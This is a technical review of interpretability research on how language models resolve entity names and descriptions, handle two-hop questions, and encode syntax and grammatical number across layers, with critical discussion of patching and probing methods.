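In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the hidden states of Gemma 2 models that separate entities the model knows from those it doesn't. One direction is active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented "Turquoise Submarine", so these directions could show how a model handles extended names. In the 2B model, which has 26 layers, the separation peaked around layer 9. These directions also affect the model's behavior. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in the chat version made it refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing that direction from its weights made it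 refuse far less often.

They selected the directions by their activity at the last token of each name, so the results do not show what happens at earlier tokens. Tracking the same directions through "New", "York" and "Times" would show whether the model recognises the city first and the newspaper afterwards.

The only causal evidence on extended names comes from Meng and colleagues' tracing of "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi Electric", where the model relied on the shorter name at the start. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) suggests that an earlier state can also serve as an address with which a later state associates new information. If so, the state at "York" could help the model find what it knows about the newspaper, even though that state represents only the city.

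## Resolving a description instead of a name

"The performer of Imagine" refers to John Lennon but contains no part of his name, so the model can't resolve it just by joining the tokens. It must also recall who performed the song. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model needs the performer's identity to recall that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call such prompts two-hop questions because the answer takes two facts in sequence. They call Lennon the bridge entity. A model that answers without writing out the first step can resolve the bridge entity only in its hidden states.

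Some descriptions are so common that they work almost like names. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* excludes phrases such as "17th US president" from its tests, on the grounds that a model can practically detokenize that phrase into "Andrew Johnson". Most descriptions are less familiar, and the model has to compute what they refer to.

### Where a description resolves

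Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-hop questions from the Wikidata database and tested six models. They removed any question that a model could answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", since doing so doesn't require the bridge entity. For each model, they compared a few hundred questions where it answered both the whole question and its first step correctly with a few hundred where it answered each step correctly on its own but failed on the whole question.

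They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the description, here "Imagine", and at the final position, "is". They inserted each state at every target layer, generated three texts each time, and counted a success if any text named the entity. The table shows the average layer at which this first worked, for questions the models answered correctly:

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at end of description | Answer, at final position |
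|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity came first in every model, between 14 and 34 per cent of the way through the layers. In Pythia 12B, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had decoded famous names at layers 2 to 5, while descriptions took until layer 5 on average. Descriptions therefore seem to resolve in the early layers too, though somewhat later than names. The averages include only the 46 to 75 per cent of cases in which the bridge entity was readable at the end of the description.

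The layers given for the answer are probably too early. In Llama 3 8B, Agarwal could not reliably transfer an entity to the final position before layer 20, even for one-step questions. Getting one success among dozens of decoding attempts is easier than changing the model's own answer.

Biran and colleagues conclude that the bridge entity moves to the final position in the middle layers and that later layers carry out the second step there. But in three of the six models, the bridge entity became readable at the final position later, on average, than the answer did. Attention may instead extract "Yoko Ono" directly from the state at "Imagine", much as Geva and colleagues found for ordinary names. Under either explanation, the model resolves the description before it retrieves the answer.

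### Sending a state back to an earlier layer

Each layer runs only once per token, so a bridge entity that resolves late may miss the layers that could supply the next fact. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching:

1. Run the question and save the hidden state at one position after a later layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the same question again and overwrite the state at the same position after an earlier layer, say layer 8.
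3. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.

Layers 9 to 20 then process the state a second time. When the patch was at the end of the description, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model. The range was 36 to 62 per cent when the patch was at the final position.

The patch adds no information from outside the question, and the model could already recall both facts separately. The patch's success therefore suggests that the first run produced a useful state too late for the layers that needed it. The layer at which the bridge entity became readable partly supports this explanation. In Llama 3 8B, this was layer 11.9 on average when the model failed and layer 8.9 when it succeeded, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the entity became readable slightly earlier when the model failed.

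The repair rates overstate what back-patching can do, because a question counts as repaired if any one pair of a later and an earlier layer works, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept all the originally correct answers correct, but under the same rule this means only that at least one pair kept each answer correct. They say the method is not practical unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

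The same problem affects an earlier repair by Ghandeharioun and colleagues. They generated 1,104 two-step questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could answer both steps separately. One asked for "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic". They copied the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic" onto the last token of "The current CEO of", so the model could continue as if it had just read the company's name. These were the results:

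| Method | Correct answers | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 19.57% | 1 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 35.71% | 1 |
| Patch | 50% | Up to 1,600 pairs of layers |

The 50 per cent is the share of questions for which at least one of the 1,600 pairs worked. The experimenters found the successful pair by checking the output against the right answer, which requires knowing the answer in advance. The step-by-step prompt had a further disadvantage, because the model could write only 20 tokens, hardly enough to reason and then answer. The prompt's score is not a whole number of cases out of 46, so it must come from a different number of questions.

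The sample is also narrow. In 33 of the 46 questions, the description identified a country by one of its foods, and the question asked for its capital, largest city, language or currency. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge using their knowledge of how the questions were built.

A fairer test fixes the layers beforehand. Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Patching*, always copied states from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B and trained a classifier to choose which positions to patch. It chose nearly all of them. Patching raised the share of correct answers to 1,024 two-step questions from 18.45 to 23.63 per cent, while step-by-step prompting reached 27.44. The gain is much smaller than the 41 per cent of failures that Biran and colleagues repaired in the same model, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Jan and colleagues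 included questions whose separate facts the model may not have known. They also seem to have trained the classifier on the same questions, which would inflate the gain.

### Reading an entity too soon

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, describe late resolution as a race. While the model computes a word's referent at one position, later positions already take information from that position. If they do so before the referent is resolved, they get the wrong one, and any later correction goes unused.

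They tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B-it, which has 42 layers. In one prompt, the speaker holds a fishing rod and sees a bank, and the model must answer whether the bank is a geographical feature. They paired each question with its opposite (here, whether the bank is a financial institution) and required the model to answer both correctly. Adding unrelated sentences to the prompt made errors much more frequent. Using Patchscopes, they found that these sentences also delayed the correct reading. In a prompt about a water source, for example, the state at "spring" decoded as a Java programming framework at layer 0, as the season at layer 6 and as the water source only at layer 8.

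Later positions appear to stop taking information from the clue (the fishing rod) about halfway through the model. Lepori and colleagues found that blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy in early layers but made no difference after roughly layer 20. In a smaller Gemma model with 26 layers, the cutoff was around layer 10, so it seems to depend on the model's depth.

Back-patching the ambiguous word raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points when they chose the best pair of layers for each question pair. They added two controls that make this result more informative than the earlier repairs:

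- **Frozen state.** They held the copied state constant in every layer between the target and the source, so it received no extra processing. The gain was similar, which suggests that the model needed the resolved state earlier rather than more computation on it.
- **Random noise.** They added slight noise to the word's state instead, with about 200 attempts per question pair. This helped only modestly, so the number of attempts alone does not explain the gain. But noise of at most 5 per cent is a much milder change than swapping in a state from another layer.

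Many pairs of layers gave smaller improvements, but no single pair came close to the 30-point gain. The evidence for the race is therefore good, but the size of the repair depends on choosing the layers after seeing the results. These prompts involve ambiguous words, renamed capitals and people's genders rather than descriptions, but the later tokens depend on the earlier one in the same way.

Models also fail for reasons other than late resolution. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran Biran and colleagues' questions through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and divided the failures into two kinds. In one kind, the model could take the same second step when a different description led to the bridge entity. The bridge entity was then readable at the final position about 60 per cent of the time, and back-patching was the better repair. Yao and colleagues suggest that the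 entity had arrived but its signal was too weak.

In the other failures, the model could not take the second step from any of the descriptions tested. The bridge entity was readable nearly half the time at the end of the description, but less than 20 per cent of the time at the final position. Copying the state from the description straight to the final position usually worked better in these cases. The model had apparently resolved many of these descriptions but failed to pass on the result.

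The model may also resolve a description into a form that the second step cannot use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) followed a model through training and replaced the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from another context. The results support the idea that a model becomes able to answer two-step questions as its representations of an entity in different contexts become more similar. If so, the state for "the performer of Imagine" must resemble the one that other mentions of Lennon produce. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning but could combine an invented fact with a real one. So how a model learned the facts matters, as well as how many layers it has.

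A shortage of layers does not seem to be the whole problem, because running them twice only partly solves it. *DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a small transformer this way on invented facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions but remained far from perfect, especially with facts that had never appeared in two-step questions during training. Adding tokens after the question also helps, although it gives the model more positions rather than more layers. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 per cent of two-step questions correctly when it answered immediately, and 60 per cent when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question.

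### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

All this evidence comes from questions with at most two steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* used questions with up to four, from a collection called MQuAKE, and applied the same Patchscopes procedure to GPT-J (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B. On two-step questions, the averages for Llama 3 confirmed the expected order, with the bridge entity readable at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions that the model answered correctly, they did not:

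| Entity | First readable at the starting name | First readable at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| Starting entity | 4.37 | 28.22 |
| First bridge entity | 5.61 | 19.43 |
| Second bridge entity | 5.59 | 13.18 |
| Third bridge entity | 4.06 | 6.08 |
| Answer | 4.64 | 4.24 |

The answer was readable at the final position at layer 4.24, about 1.4 layers before the first bridge entity was readable at the starting name. If the model took the steps in order, the first bridge entity would have to appear somewhere before the answer. At the final position, the steps appeared in completely reversed order.

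*Layer-Order Inversion* explains this as broad recall followed by selection. MLPs in the early layers bring up many entities associated with the text so far, including some from later steps, and attention in deeper layers selects among them. The probability of an answer $e$ to a question $q$ is then a sum over possible paths $\pi$:

$$P(e \mid q) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid q)\, P(e \mid \pi, q)$$

One path resolves each bridge entity in turn. Another goes directly from the words of the question to the answer. For example, "spouse" and "Imagine" together might suggest Yoko Ono without the model first identifying Lennon. For two-step questions, the path through the bridge entity is usually the most likely, so the results look like a strict sequence on average. With more steps, that path can fail in more places, and the direct path matters more.

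The average layers are weak evidence for this account. Each average depends on the first successful decoding, so a single chance match in an early layer can lower it. After the researchers removed the 90 per cent of outputs least similar to the questions, the gap between the answer and the first bridge entity shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. When they applied the same filter within each question, the gap was 0.8 layers. In GPT-J, the answer to four-step questions appeared about four layers after the first bridge entity, though only 42 questions qualified.

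Counts of individual questions are more convincing. Among questions for which both the answer and the first bridge entity were readable in Llama 3, the answer appeared first in 37 per cent of two-step questions, 46 per cent of three-step questions and 70 per cent of four-step questions. Chance matches alone are unlikely to explain this steady rise, unless the answers to longer questions are also easier to match by chance. But the two accounts agree about two-step questions only on average, since the answer appeared first in more than a third of those counted.

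An answer that can be read from early layers may not contribute to the output. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced single states in a normal run with states from a run with noise added to the starting name, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early states at the last few tokens of the question mattered more than those at the starting name, and the difference grew with the length of the question. Early states at the last few tokens mattered much less in Llama 3. The reversal is therefore clearest in Llama 3, which seems to make less use of the early answer.

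Yao and colleagues found direct evidence that models use the bridge entity in two-step questions. They took questions such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" and replaced the representation of France at the final position with one of China. The answer changed to match the new country (here, "Renminbi") in 85 per cent of cases in Llama 3 and 97 per cent in Qwen2.5. Back-patching results do not distinguish between the accounts, because *Layer-Order Inversion* can also explain them. Inserting a deeper state into an early layer may simply make the right answer easier to recall there.

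The early answers may also reflect the choice of questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, warn that a model can answer such questions because the starting entity and the answer occurred together in its training text, so they excluded questions where this might have happened. *Layer-Order Inversion* selected questions by whether the model answered the whole question and each step correctly, which doesn't rule out this shortcut.

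Llama 3 8B answered 41 per cent of the four-step MQuAKE questions for which it could answer every step. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* used questions designed to make shortcuts difficult, and much stronger models did little or no better than chance on four steps. The questions differ in other ways too, but an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have resolved three bridge entities in sequence where Gemini 3 Pro could not. Many of Llama's correct answers probably came from direct associations. If so, the early appearance of the answer shows how a model can answer without resolving the description.

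## Probing for grammar: which layers encode parts of speech and sentence structure

To understand "the performer of Imagine", a reader has to use grammar to connect "of Imagine" with "performer". Many researchers believe that a model's early layers handle grammar and its later layers handle meaning. Much of this belief goes back to Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), who compared the layers of BERT using probes (small classifiers trained on hidden states). Their title, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, refers to older language software that ran in fixed stages. It labelled parts of speech, then analysed sentence structure, then worked out who did what and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues reported much the same order in BERT's layers, although BERT has no such stages built in.

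### The order of tasks in BERT

They tested BERT-large, which has 24 layers, on eight tasks:

| Task | What the probe must decide |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on |
| Constituents | What kind of phrase some words form |
| Dependencies | How one word depends grammatically on another |
| Entities | Whether a name belongs to a person, a place or an organisation |
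| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing |
| Semantic proto-roles | Finer properties of a role, such as whether someone acted deliberately |
| Relations | How two things are related, for example as cause and effect |

The probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so it could use information about the rest of the sentence only if BERT had added it to those vectors.

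Tenney and colleagues measured the depth of each task in two ways. In one, the probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights in training. The average layer number under these weights is the task's "centre of gravity". In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. If $S(\ell)$ is the score of the probe that reads layers 0 to $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of layers, the "expected layer" is

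$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,[S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)]}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} [S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)]}$$

Suppose a four-layer model scores 60 per cent with the embeddings alone (layer 0), then 80, 85, 90 and 90 as layers 1 to 4 are added. The gains are 20, 5, 5 and 0, so the expected layer is (1×20 + 2×5 + 3×5) / 30 = 1.5. The calculation leaves out the first 60 per cent because those cases need no context.

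By these measures, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was broadly the same in the 12-layer BERT-base. Much of the part-of-speech information was available before the first layer, since a probe got 89 per cent of the tags right from the embeddings. Many of these tags could be found by looking words up in a dictionary, because most words have one usual part of speech.

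For many tasks, scores rose most in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights favoured layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that a probe can guess many easy cases from shallow statistics, while hard cases may only be resolved in much later layers. In one hard case, "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers of BERT-base labelled "toronto" as a place. In higher layers, after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. BERT could use the later word "playoffs" as a clue, whereas a left-to-right model processing "toronto" would have only "he smoked" as context.

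### Closer tests of the order

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) found that the expected layers correlated very strongly with the order of the pipeline (0.93), but the centres of gravity correlated only weakly (0.32).

Niu and colleagues also object to the expected layer as a measure. For the tasks most concerned with meaning, the gains are spread over nearly all the layers. Even gains over 24 layers would give an expected layer of 12.5, even though no layer mattered more than another. A high value can therefore mean that information builds up throughout the model rather than arriving late. In all eight tasks, the largest single gain came in the first four layers, and in six of them in layer 1. They argue that the results fit equally well with a model that processes grammar and meaning in parallel.

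They then built their own probe, which learns separately for each sentence how much weight to give each layer and token. They ran it on ten other tasks in BERT-base with 20 random seeds. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the pipeline and 0 means no relation, the order of the layers scored 0.50. Without the two simplest tasks, which concern the length of a sentence and the words it contains, the score fell to 0.13. The most important layer also varied between sentences and between seeds.

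These tests separate simple facts about the words from everything else, but they don't separate grammar from meaning. The second result is weaker evidence against the pipeline than it looks, because the test set classes tense and the subject's number as meaning. Niu and colleagues agree that both are arguably grammatical, in which case they should appear in the same layers as the other grammar tasks.

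The pipeline remains influential. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that language models process syntax before meaning, and partially confirms it. But that consensus places both stages in the deep layers, so even if the order is correct, it doesn't show that early layers process syntax.

### What the probe learns by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label check for probes that merely memorise. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In the control task for dependencies, they randomly chose whether each word would attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and used the same choice for every occurrence of that word.

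They probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent model that came before BERT:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear (a single matrix) | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | Small neural network | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

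The two part-of-speech probes were almost equally accurate, but the neural network probe could learn nearly any labelling of the words. It also predicted dependencies slightly better under random rules than under real grammar.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. The same may be true of early transformer layers, so a high part-of-speech score there is weak evidence that the model has computed anything from context.

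Low selectivity has more than one explanation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a control task. A hidden state that preserves a word's identity makes any label for that word easier to learn, so the model contributes to the control score too. The paper's prompt-based method got 74 per cent of the random labels right, about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. That would make it the least selective method compared, although another test in the same study indicated the opposite. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that nobody can tell what the probe relied on.

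### Finding a whole sentence in the vectors

Tenney and colleagues' dependency probe received two connected words and had to name the connection. Hewitt and Manning (2019) studied the different task of finding the connections in a whole sentence. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, they tested whether distances between hidden states match distances in the sentence's parse tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on.

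The tree for "The singer from Wales waited" has four links: The–singer, singer–from, from–Wales and singer–waited. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Wales" and "waited" are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, because the path runs through "from" and "singer".

The structural probe is a single matrix $B$, the same for every sentence, that transforms the hidden states $h$. The squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is then

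$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ to make the average difference between this number and the tree distance as small as possible. A perfect probe might transform the five hidden states into these vectors:

| Word | Vector after transformation |
|---|---|
| The | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| singer | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| from | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Wales | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| waited | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

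The squared distance between two words is the sum of the squared differences between their entries:

$$\text{singer–waited: } 0+0+0+1 = 1 \qquad \text{Wales–waited: } 0+1+1+1 = 3$$

Both match the tree, as do the other eight pairs. Squared distances work because each link can have its own direction at right angles to the others, so every link on a path adds 1 to the squared distance.

To recover the tree, the experimenter joins the closest words first and skips any link that would close a loop. If an imperfect probe put "waited" at a distance of 1.4 from "Wales" and 1.9 from "singer", this procedure would wrongly attach the verb to "Wales". The other three of the four links would still be right, so the attachment score would be 75 per cent. The score does not depend on the direction or type of each link.

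On newspaper sentences, Hewitt and Manning got the following scores:

| Vectors | Attachment score |
|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% |
| ELMo's embeddings, without context | 26.8% |
| ELMo's embeddings after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% |

The probe did poorly on the embeddings, so it couldn't learn to parse from just any set of vectors. It reached its full score with about 64 to 128 dimensions, out of 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large.

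The best layers were a little past the middle of both models. This is compatible with Tenney and colleagues' results, because a probe can often identify the relation between two given words at an earlier layer than a single matrix can recover every link in the sentence. Other work mostly agrees about the middle layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) notes that earlier reviews placed much of a model's syntactic information there. But BERT and its variants account for 58 per cent of the results in the 337 articles it reviews, so this agreement is weaker evidence about models that process text from left to right.

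### Left-to-right models

In these models, anything that marks the link between "singer" and "waited" must be in the state at "waited", the later word.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes to recover whole-sentence structure from 32 models, 21 of them left-to-right. Scores typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the peak was in the first half. But some traces of structure extend well beyond those layers. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) measured how finite clauses, those with a tensed verb, affected probe readings in 13 left-to-right models from four families. The effect was statistically significant in 94 per cent of layers in the median model and 63 per cent in the lowest.

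*Derivational Probing* (2025) examined the order in which models build the parts of a tree. It calculated one expected layer for the links inside phrases, such as those in "the singer from Wales", and another for the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, such as singer–waited. In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases developed first and the verb's links later. In GPT-2 small (12 layers) and GPT-2 medium (24 layers), the two developed at about the same depth. The order from local phrases to whole clauses, which fits the pipeline well, may therefore depend on reading in both directions. Niu and colleagues' objection to expected layers also applies here, since two processes spread over the whole model would appear to happen at the same depth.

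The layer where a verb's main links form might affect whether a model gets the grammar right. When BERT-base failed to match a verb to its subject, it had often formed these links unusually early, while BERT-large had formed them late. But the models failed on only 16 and 17 of 1,000 sentences, too few to establish an ideal depth.

A 2022 forum post placed syntax much earlier in a left-to-right model, conjecturing that roughly the first eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers handle syntax and join multi-token words. The main clue was that attention from the final position is widely spread in these layers and then shifts abruptly to the first token, but this pattern isn't a test of syntax. Busigin and Pinter's patching results support the conjecture about multi-token words only for words of two fragments, since longer words took more layers.

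### Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

A probe may be able to decode a syntax tree that the model doesn't use to predict words. Only 19 per cent of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions to test this. Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene, but they ran a weaker test, checking whether models whose trees are easier to decode are also better at grammar.

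The study tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Across the 32 models, the structural probe's scores explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP results, and chance could easily produce a relationship that weak. Two other kinds of syntactic probe predicted the results no better.

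Of the 13 areas of grammar in BLiMP, only the agreement of words like "themselves" showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this was a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted one area, irregular word forms.

With only 32 models, a modest relationship could go unnoticed, and when BLiMP scores are high, there is little variation between models to predict. Testing individual sentences avoids both problems. For four difficult sets of sentences, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model passed on the same sentence. In three of the sets, the two results matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models, so a probe's success on a sentence did little to predict whether the model would pass.

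*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) added information from parse trees to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. This raised attachment scores, mainly in the lower and upper layers, and also improved the models' BLiMP scores. This suggests that the two scores can rise together within a model even if they aren't correlated across models. But the added component could have improved each separately, so the result doesn't show that making the trees easier to decode caused the better grammatical judgements.

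Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared probes and behaviour on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A model that always chooses the nearest noun gets the first right and the second wrong. Qwen3-14B Instruct had to choose the right paraphrase of such sentences in English, Chinese and German:

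| Type of sentence | Model's answers correct | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| "Told" (nearest noun is right) | 95.8% | 100% |
| "Promised" (nearest noun is wrong) | 58.3% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents the right answer but tends to rely on the nearest noun when it responds. The evidence is weak, because each row covers only 24 sentences and the probe's score comes from its best layer and best combination of words, which inflates it. The gap between the probe's score and the model's own also varied between models. In Gemma-4 E4B, the best probe reached only 60 per cent over all the sentences, while the model's answers reached 56 per cent.

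## Subject-verb agreement: following grammatical number through the layers

A single grammatical fact is easier to trace through a model than a whole parse tree. In "The man in the park is" and "The men in the park are", the verb has to match the first noun in number (singular or plural), even though "park" is closer. The model predicts the verb at "park", so the number has to reach that position from "man" or "men". The state at the first noun marks the number, attention carries it to "park", and something there then favours "is" or "are".

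Only the second step clearly requires syntax, because the model has to take the number from "men" and ignore "park". The first step may not require any syntax, since "man" and "men" are different tokens with different embeddings, and the number may be available before any layer has run.

### The first patching experiments

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, patched five sizes of GPT-2, with 6 to 48 layers, as well as Transformer-XL (18 layers) and XLNet (12 layers). They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some structures the verb directly followed its subject, and in others the two were separated by adverbs, a phrase like "in the park" or a relative clause.

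They changed one entry of a layer's vector at a time and measured the effect on the ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the right verb's. Suppose that after "The man in the park" a model gives "is" 10 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, a ratio of 0.1. If setting one entry to its value from "The men in the park" raises the ratio to 0.12, the effect is

$$\frac{0.12-0.10}{0.10} = 0.2$$

The effects in GPT-2 kept rising with depth when the verb directly followed the subject. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the model has two mechanisms, one for adjacent subjects and verbs and one for separated ones.

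A simpler possibility is that one mechanism produces both patterns. The fall to zero suggests that the researchers patched the subject's position, since information at "men" cannot reach "park" after the last attention layer. When the verb comes right after the subject, the subject's position is also the final position, so information about its number can affect the prediction without moving. This would not by itself explain XLNet, where the effects fell to zero for every structure.

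The peak at layer 0 is weak evidence about grammar, because the prompts differ there and models with random weights also peaked there, though at tiny values. The deeper layers are more informative. At layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, grammatically similar structures shared more of the important entries than dissimilar ones did, and this pattern matched the researchers' ranking of similarity more closely than at any other layer. The best match came at layer 15 of 18 in Transformer-XL and layer 8 of 12 in XLNet.

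### From a plural noun to a plural verb

A single entry or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a vector $h$ as a short list of "features" from a very long list, then rebuilds the vector from them. Leaving out constant terms,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z$$

where TopK keeps the largest entries of $z$ (32 in the study below) and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. Researchers then find out what each feature responds to and change it to see what it does.

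Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained such autoencoders on the embeddings of Pythia-70M and on the outputs of its attention and MLPs. The model has six layers, numbered from 0. They measured the model's preference for singular or plural forms across 367 verbs, because features that affect only "is" and "are" may represent something else, such as tense.

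The autoencoders captured 80 to 90 per cent of the variation in nearly all these vectors. Autoencoders trained on an untrained copy of the model did about as well, however, so a good reconstruction is no evidence that the features mean anything. That evidence has to come from changing them. In sentences like "The men in the park", Solinsky and Pakhomov found the following chain:

1. The embedding of "men" already contains plural features. One responds mainly to people, such as "men" and "workers", and another to objects, such as "lamps".
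2. The MLP in layer 0 adds more plural features at "men".
3. Attention in layer 2 brings the number to the next token, "in".
4. Attention in layer 4 writes a feature at "park" that is active when the main subject is plural.
5. Attention in layer 5, the last layer, adds features at "park" that favour plural verbs. Some of this information comes directly from "men".
6. At the output, a feature favours singular verbs by default, and a plural subject suppresses it.

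A plural noun acts through "in" partly by inhibiting a singular feature there, which would otherwise inhibit the plural feature in layer 4.

To test these links, Solinsky and Pakhomov set a feature in the plural sentence to its value in the singular one. In sentences like "The men that the dog sees", doing this to the main plural feature of layer 0 moved a plural-verb feature in layer 5 about 75 per cent of the way to its singular value. It also shifted the choice of verb strongly towards the singular.

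In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular to agree with "mother", but the plural "boys" can lead the model to predict a plural verb. When the main subject is plural, the model writes the layer 4 feature at every token of the relative clause, including tokens where it causes errors. Removing the feature from the last token corrected much of the error. The model apparently copies the main subject's number to later tokens before it is needed to predict a verb.

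Adding a feature can strongly affect a model's output even if the model does not normally use that feature in the given sentence. Another feature in layer 4 strongly favoured plural verbs when the researchers added it after a relative clause. Without this intervention, it followed the number of the noun inside the clause, so it could not have been responsible for agreement with the main subject. The researchers therefore also checked whether a feature normally differs between singular and plural sentences.

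The chain does not explain how attention selects "men". Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for features that identify the subject in the vectors one important head uses to compute its attention weights. Removing a feature cut the transfer of number by more than half for 11.0 per cent of the features, but removing a random direction did the same in 11.6 per cent of cases. They therefore could not decompose this step, the one that most clearly involves syntax.

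### Plural as the marked number

Nearly all the noun features that mattered were active for plurals. Features for singular nouns appeared only in the longest sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default, as linguists have proposed for many human languages.

They repeated the search on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. The table shows the strongest feature in each model for sentences with a phrase like "in the park". A value of 1 would mean that changing the feature moved the verb preference all the way to the other sentence's preference.

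| Model | Layers | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 26 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 32 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In all the tests of the two larger models, only one of the features that mattered was active for singular nouns. But in Llama, adding the plural feature had a larger effect than removing it, while in the other two models removing it had the larger effect. The check confirms that larger models mark plural on the noun before the first layer, but it covered only the embeddings, so it does not test whether they carry the number to the verb through the same chain.

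The individual effects do not sum to the total effect. In Pythia-70M, the effects of the eight embedding features that passed the threshold for these sentences total about 3.5, while the whole difference between the sentences is 1. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split what should be one feature into several.

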